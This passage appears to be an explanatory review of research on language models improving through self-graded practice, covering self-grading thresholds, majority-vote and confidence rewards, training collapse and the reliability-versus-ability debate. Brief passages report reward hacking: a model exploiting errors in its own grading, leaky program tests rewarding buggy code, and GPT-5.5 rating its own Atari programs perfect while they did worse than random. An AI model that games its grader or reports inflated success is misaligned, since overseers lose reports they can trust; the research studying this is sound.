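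With a curriculum of two- and three-person puzzles followed by four- and five-person ones, the model reached 44.8%, compared with 41.1% when it practised on all of them mixed together. A curriculum helped by a similar amount under oracle supervision (53.3% against 48.8%), so its advantage is not specific to self-grading.

Qi and colleagues also found evidence of where self-grading falls short when they switched the source of grades halfway through the curriculum. A model that graded itself on the easier puzzles and had true answers for the harder ones reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers throughout. With true answers first and self-grading on the harder puzzles, it reached at most 48.0%, barely above the 46.6% it had after the easier puzzles alone. Self-grading was good enough where the model already solved most puzzles, but not where it failed more than half the time. A threshold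 may therefore apply separately to each level of difficulty, so that one model can be above it on easy problems and below it on hard ones.

None of the models practised on puzzles with six to eight people, so their scores on these show how far the improvement carried over to larger puzzles. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round, and further rounds or the curriculum took it to about 21% at best. With true answers in the second round, it reached 30.2%. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 24.4% to 27.5% with revision. It scored about the same with true answers, so even true answers to easy puzzles taught it little about the hardest ones.

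### The suggested minimum of 30% accuracy

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs an accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts carry more signal than noise. In the Gemma family, the model with 7.8% accuracy barely improved, and the one with 31.0% improved a great deal. Any threshold between those two would fit these results equally well. A minimum size of 2 or 3 billion parameters would fit them too, because the larger models were more accurate.

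The figure also depends on which puzzles the test includes. It is an average over puzzles with two to eight people, but the models practised on the easiest ones, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 62% before practising. If the test had included only those puzzles, the same reasoning would have given a minimum near 60%.

The researchers' own results for a second model family don't fit a strict 30% minimum. Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned model, started at 17.3% and rose to 19.4% with either of the self-graded methods, compared with 30.6% under oracle supervision, which uses true answers. It improved from well below the suggested minimum, but only by about a sixth as much as it did with true answers. It is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model but was less accurate and improved much less, so size alone doesn't explain which models benefit. However, the two models come from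 different developers and differ in many other ways.

A model with low accuracy can also grade well. In Song and colleagues' Sudoku test, a 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, yet filtering its answers by its own grades nearly tripled that figure. Qi and colleagues themselves note that other researchers report gains from self-graded practice in models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They conclude that the threshold may depend heavily on the task or the model family.

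The theory of Rad and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that accuracy has a sharp threshold at all. For a perfect grader, their equation for q, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are wrong, becomes:

rate of change of q = −η × q^(3/2) × (1 − q)^(3/2)

Under the equation, a model that solves a problem 31% of the time learns about five times as fast as one that solves it 7.8% of the time, and about 100 times as fast as one that solves it 1% of the time. Learning slows as accuracy falls but stops only when accuracy is zero. In a real experiment, slow learning can look like a threshold below which the model doesn't improve. At 1% accuracy, only about 8% of batches of eight attempts contain a correct one, so the model learns nothing from most batches. The equation describes GRPO, and DPO will not follow it exactly, but DPO also needs a good attempt to pair with a bad one.

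### How reliable the grader has to be

The theory does predict a sharp threshold for grading reliability, at the point where a grader approves correct and wrong attempts equally often. Rad and colleagues tested that prediction with grading errors they had added themselves. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested it with naturally flawed graders, which were program tests that let some faulty code through but still favoured correct code on average. As the theory predicts, training didn't make wrongly approved programs more common in any of the three model families. In one family, they became rarer.

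The average hid problems on particular tasks. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on tasks the researchers could identify in advance.

A minimum reliability that holds for one task may not apply to another. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026), of the software company Uniphore, studied customer-service agents that improve by rewriting their instructions, without training their weights. They scored each grader by its correlation with a trusted check, where 1 is perfect agreement and a grader that always gives the same verdict scores 0. A language model that judged the agents' work on airline bookings scored 0.70, and all 12 of its errors in 80 cases came from three tasks that it misjudged repeatedly. On the same scale, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model would score 0.10 and the smallest 0.02.

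Wang and Qi do not give a minimum score. The level at which weak graders began to do harm in their experiments moved by up to 0.15 in either direction, depending on how many simulations they averaged, and they warn that a figure from one benchmark wouldn't transfer to another. They recommend measuring each grader before relying on it, because a useless one can appear to work. In the setting their company had used, a model meant to penalise imbalance in training data gave a score of exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error.

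A developer running a closed loop with no true answers can't tell whether the model is above the threshold, because measuring a grader's reliability requires at least a sample of true answers.

### Habits that practice can strengthen

Two models of the same size can improve by very different amounts from the same practice, even when the grades are accurate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown puzzles for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward came from an outside check on the answer, so neither model graded itself. Both began with similarly low accuracy. Qwen improved sharply after about 30 steps, as its solutions became longer, and finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%.

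Since the models were roughly equal in size, starting accuracy and the quality of the grades, the researchers looked at how they solved problems. They used another language model to count four habits in the solutions. In the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, verification means calculating 3 × 8 + 3/8 and finding that the result is more than 24. Backtracking means abandoning that expression and trying something else. Backward chaining means starting from the target and working out that 8 divided by one-third is 24, and subgoal setting means then looking for a way to make one-third.

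Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before training, and its accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama showed little sign of the habits at any stage. Model family mattered more than size for how often the habits appeared. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the smaller Llama but less often than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and it rarely backtracked.

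Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by fine-tuning Llama, before the practice began, on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, wrote these solutions. After this priming, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. Priming on examples with no reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

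Priming worked equally well with examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers, so Llama had learned a way of searching, not just the solutions to Countdown puzzles. The outside check could then reward the searches that succeeded. When the priming examples contained all four habits, verification and backtracking became more common during practice, while backward chaining and subgoal setting faded.

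Priming on Countdown might have taught something useful only for Countdown, so the researchers also tried broader material. They selected web pages about mathematics that showed the habits and others that mostly lacked them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers. Llama trained further on one set or the other, each with 8.3 million tokens, before practising on Countdown. It matched the smaller Qwen model after training on the set that showed the habits, but improved only a little after training on the other. Because the same model rewrote both sets, its writing style can't explain the difference.

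These experiments are good evidence that a model's habits can determine whether practice succeeds, at least on Countdown, which is mostly a search through expressions. The researchers expect other habits to help on other tasks. Rad and colleagues' theory suggests why a missing habit may never develop through practice alone. When several methods lead to correct answers, their equations predict that training will settle on whichever was most common at the start, and a method with zero probability can never appear.

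The result is weaker evidence about self-grading, because Llama learned the habits from a stronger model's examples and an outside check graded its practice. A model that checks its work as it goes can also gain almost nothing from grading the finished answer, as Lu and colleagues found with reasoning models.

### A proposed threshold for introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a more abstract threshold. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that a machine below some critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build machines as complex as itself or more so. A machine that reproduces itself needs a description of itself to work from. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system that improves itself indefinitely also needs an internal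 description of itself, which it can use to simulate its own operation.

Their argument rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s which implies that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. They use it to define a program ω that behaves like this:

ω = M(V(simulate ω for T steps))

The program simulates itself for a limited time, a function V evaluates the result, and a function M changes the code in response. The changed program can then repeat the process. The researchers prove that, in their formal model, a self-contained program that can direct any change to itself must have this kind of structure.

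The proof assumes that V and M always finish and produce an output. It doesn't show that V's evaluations are correct, and Zhang and colleagues say that their condition doesn't guarantee better performance. For practice loops, the main doubt is whether V is reliable. The self-contained program also differs from an ordinary practice loop, where a separate training algorithm changes the weights. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model improved by ten points without a description of its own weights. The conjecture concerns systems that keep improving their own means of improvement, which is much more ambitious than improving at one skill.

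Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments on whether language models can predict their own behaviour, recognise their limits and find their own errors. They concluded that current models have only fragments of introspection. But they have no scale for measuring how close a model is to the threshold, so the conjecture can't be used to predict which models will benefit from practice.

Even a program with full access to its own code couldn't grade every change perfectly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if the proposed changes are arbitrary programs that can refer to themselves, no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A procedure can do this with time limits and a finite number of proposals, but only for improvements in the score being measured. Ordinary practice loops already have such limits, so this result doesn't rule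 them out, but they face the problem that their score may be wrong.

### Grading by larger models

The largest model that Qi and colleagues trained has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and they leave larger models to future work. They did test the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as a grader of Knights and Knaves solutions, on 60 questions. Its verdicts were right between 68% and 90% of the time, depending on which of four instructions it received. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 53–60% of the time with the same instructions, so much of the larger model's advantage depended on how the instructions were worded.

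Capable models can still grade themselves badly when they also decide what to test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven recent models, including GPT-5.5, write programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised both its program and its own tests of that program. The models' weights stayed fixed, so this was not strictly a practice loop, but it shows how well the models judged their own progress.

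In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game, although its programs did worse than random play in two of them and got the lowest possible score in Pong. Part of the gap comes from the hidden evaluation, which changed how the games responded to commands in ways hidden from the models.

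Guo and colleagues then added a hidden outside check that compared each new program with the current one and rejected it if it was clearly worse. In the game Breakout, this raised GPT-5.5's average score from 7.4 to 15.2. Some of that gain may come simply from keeping the old program when a new one fails. In a smaller trial that gave every method the same number of proposals, GPT-5.5 scored 7.5 with nothing protecting the old program, 19.9 when it used its own tests to decide whether to keep the old program, and 22.0 with the outside check.

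## Using agreement or confidence as the grade

Majority-vote and confidence rewards don't require a model to judge its attempts one by one or to follow grading instructions, and the smallest Gemma model followed such instructions poorly. But both rely on the model's most common or most confident answers tending to be right.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the standard majority-vote method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model practises on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. For each question it writes 64 attempts. A program extracts the final answer from each one, and the most frequent answer, y, stands in for the true answer. An attempt with the final answer ŷ then earns the majority-vote reward:

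R(ŷ, y) = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise

GRPO updates the model on 32 of the attempts, and the next time the question comes up, the vote uses the updated model's answers. As Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the "majority" answer only needs to be more common than any other, whereas a true majority needs more than half of the votes.

The gains were large in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

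Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model could be more accurate than the majority vote of the original model. This is surprising because a model that only learned to repeat its original most common answers would match that vote at best. Some of the votes must have changed from wrong to right during practice.

### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward doesn't need final answers that match exactly, so it can apply to work that has no short answer. Zhao and colleagues built the standard example, Intuitor, which scores an attempt by its self-certainty:

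self-certainty = the average over all token positions i of KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/|V|) × the sum over all tokens j of log(|V| × pᵢ(j))

Here pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gave token j at position i, and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so the score is zero when the model gives every token the same probability and rises as the probabilities become more uneven.

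With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a self-certainty of 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. But a model that splits most of its probability evenly between two tokens, at 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%, scores 1.27, well above the first case. Self-certainty therefore depends as much on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens as on how much it gives to its top choice.

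Intuitor samples seven attempts at each problem, computes their self-certainty and passes those scores to GRPO in place of rewards for correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared three sources of reward:

| Reward | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 67.3% | 54.4% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% |
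| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Both kinds of self-grading produced most of the gain that oracle supervision did. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Intuitor improved more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on the grade-school problems. That model wrote repetitive text before practice, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to produce a readable answer.

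### What sharpening means

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked why self-graded practice should help at all, since it gives the model no new information. Their explanation is that a model can often recognise a better response than the one it would usually write, and that training can make those better responses easier to reach. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a base model towards responses to which it gives a higher score. A fully sharpened model π̂ satisfies:

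π̂(x) ≈ the response y that maximises r_self(y | x; π_base)

Here x is the prompt, π_base is the base model, and r_self is any score computed from the base model alone. For most of their theory they use the simplest score, log π_base(y | x), which is the logarithm of the probability the base model gives the whole response y.

A model can easily compute that probability for a given response. Finding the most probable response is much harder, because there are so many possible responses and choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable response overall. One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the model on it.

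The definition doesn't imply that sharpening improves anything. Huang, Block and colleagues use a separate term, the sharpening mechanism, for cases where the responses with the highest scores are also the best. To test whether this happens, they ran seven models on six tasks, sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, which suggests that probability and quality are often related.

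The most probable response may not contain the most common answer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing one particular solution that leads to a wrong answer, and a 1% chance of producing each of 30 different solutions that lead to the right one. Sharpening towards the most probable response gives the wrong answer, while a majority vote gives the right one, by 30% to 5%.

### Why the leading answer takes over

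He and colleagues worked out where the majority-vote reward leads. They began with a common training objective, which maximises the average reward minus β times the model's drift from its starting point. If p is the share of attempts that give the leading answer, the best solution to this objective raises it to:

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the leading answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 45% rises to 69%, 86%, 94% and 98% over four rounds. A real training step moves the probability in the same direction, but not as far.

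Their theorem assumes that the leading answer stays the same throughout training and that every update makes real progress towards the solution above. Under these assumptions, the leading answer's share converges to 100%. If each update reaches the best solution, the share left for other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) in each round. Responses that reach the leading answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of every other response falls to zero.

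The result holds because rewarding the leading answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote more easily and is rewarded again. This happens whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already proved a similar result.

He and colleagues checked the theorem by training a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with a share of only 7% to 15%. It remained the most common throughout training, and its share reached about 99% after 50 steps.

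Four problems are a small sample, and ordinary training uses far fewer attempts. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered among other answers. With eight attempts, the right answer would win the vote about 31% of the time, counting ties as half a win. With 64 attempts, it would win about 8% of the time. More attempts make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, so a right answer that is only the second most common wins less often.

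An invented example shows when sharpening helps. On type A questions, 40% of the model's samples give the right answer, and each wrong answer appears less often. On type B questions, 30% give the right answer and 45% give the same wrong one. Full sharpening makes the model always give its most common answer, so its accuracy rises from 40% to 100% on type A and falls from 30% to zero on type B.

| Mix of questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after full sharpening |
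|---|---|---|
| 60% type A, 40% type B | 36% | 60% |
| 30% type A, 70% type B | 33% | 30% |

Practice raises the model's accuracy on the first mix by two-thirds, even though the model starts out right less than half the time on every question. For practice to help on a single question, the right answer must be the model's most frequent one, but it can still make up less than half of the attempts. With these figures, practice raises overall accuracy when more than a third of the questions are type A. However, the model also stops giving the right answer to every type B question, where eight attempts would have included it 94% of the time before practice. Whether this trade counts as new ability is a separate dispute.

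### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority vote as the reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it did as well as the same model trained with oracle supervision, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty on drift and the number of attempts, both for majority voting and for four confidence rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable setting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

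The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole attempt made the answers too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 90%, an attempt of ten tokens has a probability of 35%, and one of 100 tokens about 0.003%. Two other rewards favoured low average uncertainty per token, so the model learned to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

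*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The votes stayed stable with a method that also used reworded versions of each question. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether maximising average self-certainty can keep improving a model, and proposes using the signal more selectively.

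In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expected majority-vote practice to give a useful signal as long as the vote had a positive generation-verification gap in every round. Their experiments also showed that this practice can fail badly. In the extreme case, which Ding (2026) describes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, the model gives the same answer to every problem. A model that always answers "0" agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the full reward each time.

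Sharpening each question separately can't explain that outcome. In the invented example, accuracy would settle at 60% or 30%, the share of questions whose leading answer is right. Something must also be turning right leading answers into wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning itself may cause part of the trouble. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model practised competitive programming with an outside check on its code. Its pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but scores also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. According to Lin, continued training narrowed the model around brittle patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote its broader programming skill.

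When a run graded by an outside check collapses, the reward falls, so a developer can stop and go back to the best version. Lin tried a rule that did this across ten successive rounds, and final pass@1 averaged 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without the rule. In a self-graded run, the reward keeps rising during the collapse, so a developer can't use it to detect the problem.

### Why more problems can make practice less stable

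In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the same base model on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training collapsed on every set of 512 or more problems and on none of 128 or fewer. Repetition was not the cause, because at 32 problems per step the model practised every problem in the smallest set 600 times and most of those in the largest only once. Training on a competition's 40 problems was also stable, which may be why TTRL works well when the model practises on a small test.

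The researchers suggest that a model can adjust to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces changes that affect everything it writes. In support of this, the model drifted about twice as far from its original behaviour with 512 problems as with 32.

Ding proposes a more precise mechanism. Some changes to a network mostly affect one problem, but others shift its answers to all problems at once, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Ding represents this with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. The sign of a score zᵢ shows which answer the model prefers on problem i, and its size shows how strongly:

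zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The value uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ is the strength of that shared influence. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives a push from all of it. As long as the model is undecided on many problems, a small random shift in v tips some of the votes, and rewarding those votes pushes v further in the same direction. Once the model is confident on each problem, a small shift changes nothing. The result depends on which happens first, and a larger N slows the separate problems down without slowing v. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

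N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, and G is smaller when the model starts more confident. Doubling λ therefore cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter, and a confident model can practise safely on more problems.

In Ding's simulations, the leading answer was right on 80% of problems at the start. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed close to 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50%, the chance level with two answers, while the reward rose to 0.999. So practice can ruin a model even when most of its votes are right at first. With one choice of settings, the critical number was about 536. This is close to the figures of He and colleagues, but the match means little because Ding chose the value of λ.

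Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. It never happened in a version designed so that no change could push all the answers the same way, and it returned when Ding restored such a shared influence. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. But measurements taken before training predicted the result no better than always predicting collapse, and Ding tested no pre-trained language model. The theory plausibly explains the pattern that He and colleagues found, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate a safe number of problems.

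### Gains from wrong votes

Links between problems can also help. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. During training, the vote was right on one or two problems in a few early steps and on none after step 100. The model still improved on two sets of competition problems.

In a related test, the researchers trained the model separately on six problems where the most rewarded attempt was usually wrong, and checked its answers to two other problems. Both answers changed from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's answers to these two problems had also become right when it practised on them directly, so it was evidently already close to solving them. When it practised on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, its preferred answer changed between right and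 wrong on only three.

Wrong answers probably didn't teach the model correct mathematics. Practice may have made it give its most common answer more often across questions, which helps wherever that answer is right. The model may also have learned to present its answers properly, as Song and colleagues found in their first round of training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that gains can come even from meaningless rewards, or from test problems that were already in a model's training data. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the votes carried useful information.

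### Using collapse as a forecast

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have no settled way to tell in advance when a model's votes are reliable enough to train on. He et al. suggest running the practice until it fails. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards match the rewards that true answers would give. By then, almost all attempts agree on a wrong answer and earn a 1 instead of a 0.

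They measured it in seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from reinforcement learning with true answers. How long a model lasted predicted these gains more accurately than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring it used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models in full. A developer could use it to choose a base model before paying for a long training run.

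The sample is only seven models, three of which collapsed by step 22 while the other four lasted beyond step 110. The measure may therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones better than it ranks similar models. He and colleagues also say that the measure requires no true answers. That is true of the training, but calculating the 1% figure requires them because it compares the model's rewards with the correct ones.

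The same study gives a reason to doubt its claim that collapse is inevitable. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but fell almost to zero by step 200 for the corresponding base model. Longer training might have made the first model collapse too, but the experiment didn't show that.

### Keeping other answers in play

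If rewarding agreement causes collapse, one remedy is to reward some disagreement as well. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large a bonus for rare answers has to be. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree and one differs. The seven each earn 1 for agreeing, and the rare answer's bonus is larger than theirs by c × log 7, where c sets the size of the bonus. The total rewards are equal when c = 1/log 7, or about 0.51. Below that value the common answer keeps becoming more frequent, and above it the rare one does.

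That figure applies when the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added after that step has to be about two to three times larger. Hwang and Hwang derived both results from a simplified model that treats one problem at a time, then tested them on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 128 problems from MATH-500. They chose the problems so that Qwen's leading answer was wrong on half of them at the start.

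By step 200, the model trained without a bonus had settled almost entirely on one answer for 66–79% of the problems counted. With the bonus added before the division at c = 0.6, the figure was below 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division didn't prevent collapse. The threshold for the bonus added before the division was between 0.45 and 0.6, consistent with the prediction.

The bonus prevented collapse, but it left the model less accurate on a single attempt than practice without the bonus did. Pass@1 was 35.4% before practice, 48.1% after practice without the bonus, and 36.5% after practice with it. Pass@32 was higher with the bonus, at 71.0% against 56.1%, because the samples still included a right answer on more problems. When a separate grading model chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, both lower than the 60.3% the model scored before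 practice.

In the one-problem model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so a leading wrong answer keeps its lead, though by a smaller margin. To correct the error, training needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one by checking answers with a tool before the vote, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning.

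### Verdicts on a task that is easy to check

Grading by the model's own verdict, unlike voting, can reward a rare correct answer, such as the one correct expression in the batch of eight for the 24 puzzle. In the Countdown experiment of He and colleagues, verdicts worked better than confidence as rewards, and their accuracy also changed differently over time. The verdicts' accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit errors in its own grading. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

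The researchers take this as a sign that training on verdicts can avoid the collapse that training on votes or confidence leads to. But Countdown is a favourable case for self-grading, and instruction tuning greatly affected the result. The instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model's final score, and finished above 80%.

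## Whether practice adds ability or only reliability

A model that solves a puzzle one time in eight before practice and seven times in eight afterwards has become more reliable, but it could already solve the puzzle. If practice adds only reliability, the gains must stop once the model consistently gives the best answer it can find. The model may improve much further if practice can also add new abilities.

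The usual argument for a limit is about information. The writer Gwern Branwen made it in comments on *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a 2022 post by harsimony. The post suggested that improvement depends on the quality of the filter that selects a model's training examples. Branwen thought it was more important to ask "where is new information coming from?"

### The information argument

For a closed loop, the argument has four steps:

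1. The loop receives no new facts about the right answers.
2. The model's attempts and grades depend only on its weights and on chance, so they contain nothing about the right answers that the weights didn't already contain.
3. Training combines the old weights with those attempts and grades, so the new weights can't contain more about the right answers than the old ones did.
4. Practice can therefore only rearrange what the model already holds, and the gains end when the model is making full use of it.

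Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove a formal version of the first three steps. Let X be what the model is trying to learn and P_t its weights after t rounds. The mutual information I(P_t; X) is the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about X. Then:

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. The theorem applies only if no new information about that thing enters after the start. An answer key adds such information, and practice questions from outside can too, since their wording may contain facts.

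Branwen's example is the grammatical gender of French nouns. *Table* is feminine and *bureau*, a desk, is masculine, and a model that has never seen any hint of this can't work it out by thinking. If a model guesses that an unfamiliar noun is masculine 60% of the time, majority-vote practice will push that to 100%, whether or not the noun is masculine. But nouns ending in *-tion* are nearly always feminine, and a model that has absorbed this pattern could learn through practice to apply it more consistently.

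Practice can still produce a large gain when a model already has a skill but rarely uses it. Branwen described an OpenAI experiment in which a small version of GPT-3 learned from a large version's French translations. The small model improved greatly, although simple sentences contain very little information about French. Branwen's explanation was that it already had much of the French it needed but was uncertain which task to perform. Majority voting similarly strengthens the better of the approaches a model already has. Huang, Block and colleagues later formalised a similar idea as sharpening. Branwen expected it to work only once, with perhaps a few more rounds of small improvements, which fits the rapid saturation that Song and colleagues measured.

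### What computation can add

AlphaGo Zero learned Go strategy from only the rules and a great deal of computation, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Before each move, a search program guided by a neural network explored possible continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone, so training the network to imitate the search improved the network. The network also learned to predict who would win. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

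Branwen treated Go as an exception because a program can uncover all the game's complexity by playing it out. The formal inequality still holds for Go, but it doesn't measure playing strength. The best move in any position follows from the rules, so someone with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. With no uncertainty to reduce, the mutual information is zero for both a beginner and a champion.

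*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes the same criticism using AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. Standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the theory ignores how much computation is needed. For example, the product of two large primes determines both of them, but finding them can take an impractical amount of work. The paper introduces epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

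They illustrated the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that update by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Language models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and learned to predict the row after 48 updates. Under one rule, the pattern was so regular that the models learned it quickly and had little left to learn. Under another, the result looked random and the models learned almost nothing. Under a third, they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. All three rules take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create something worth learning but doesn't always do so.

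The information argument therefore applies to arbitrary facts but not to consequences that a model can work out and check. The solution to the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle follows from arithmetic, so a model that knows arithmetic needs only a good search and a reliable check. AlphaGo Zero had both, and its check was an outside one because a program applied the rules of Go without error to produce each game result. A language model that grades itself may know the rules and still apply them wrongly. AlphaGo Zero shows that practice can add ability without new facts, but it didn't grade itself.

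### Using pass@k to tell the two apart

Researchers usually test for new ability by comparing pass@k before and after practice. If practice only adds reliability, the trained model should score higher when k is small, and the original model should catch up as k grows. If practice adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original doesn't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After practice, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem would show only the improvement.

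Pass@k at large k is limited as evidence of ability because a model with many attempts can guess the right answer. Guessing is harder on mathematics problems with open answers than on multiple-choice questions, but a model can still reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attributes some of base models' correct answers to such coincidences. A drop in pass@k after training could therefore partly reflect fewer lucky guesses.

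There is also no natural value of k at which to stop. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. What counts as a new ability therefore depends on how many attempts seem reasonable. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would need about ten billion attempts to solve the problem. If practice on shorter problems raised each step to 90%, it would succeed 35% of the time. Training would only have shifted probabilities, but the model could now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

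### The dispute over reinforcement learning with outside checks

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained with outside checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, it compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families with versions that had practised on problems with known answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics with images.

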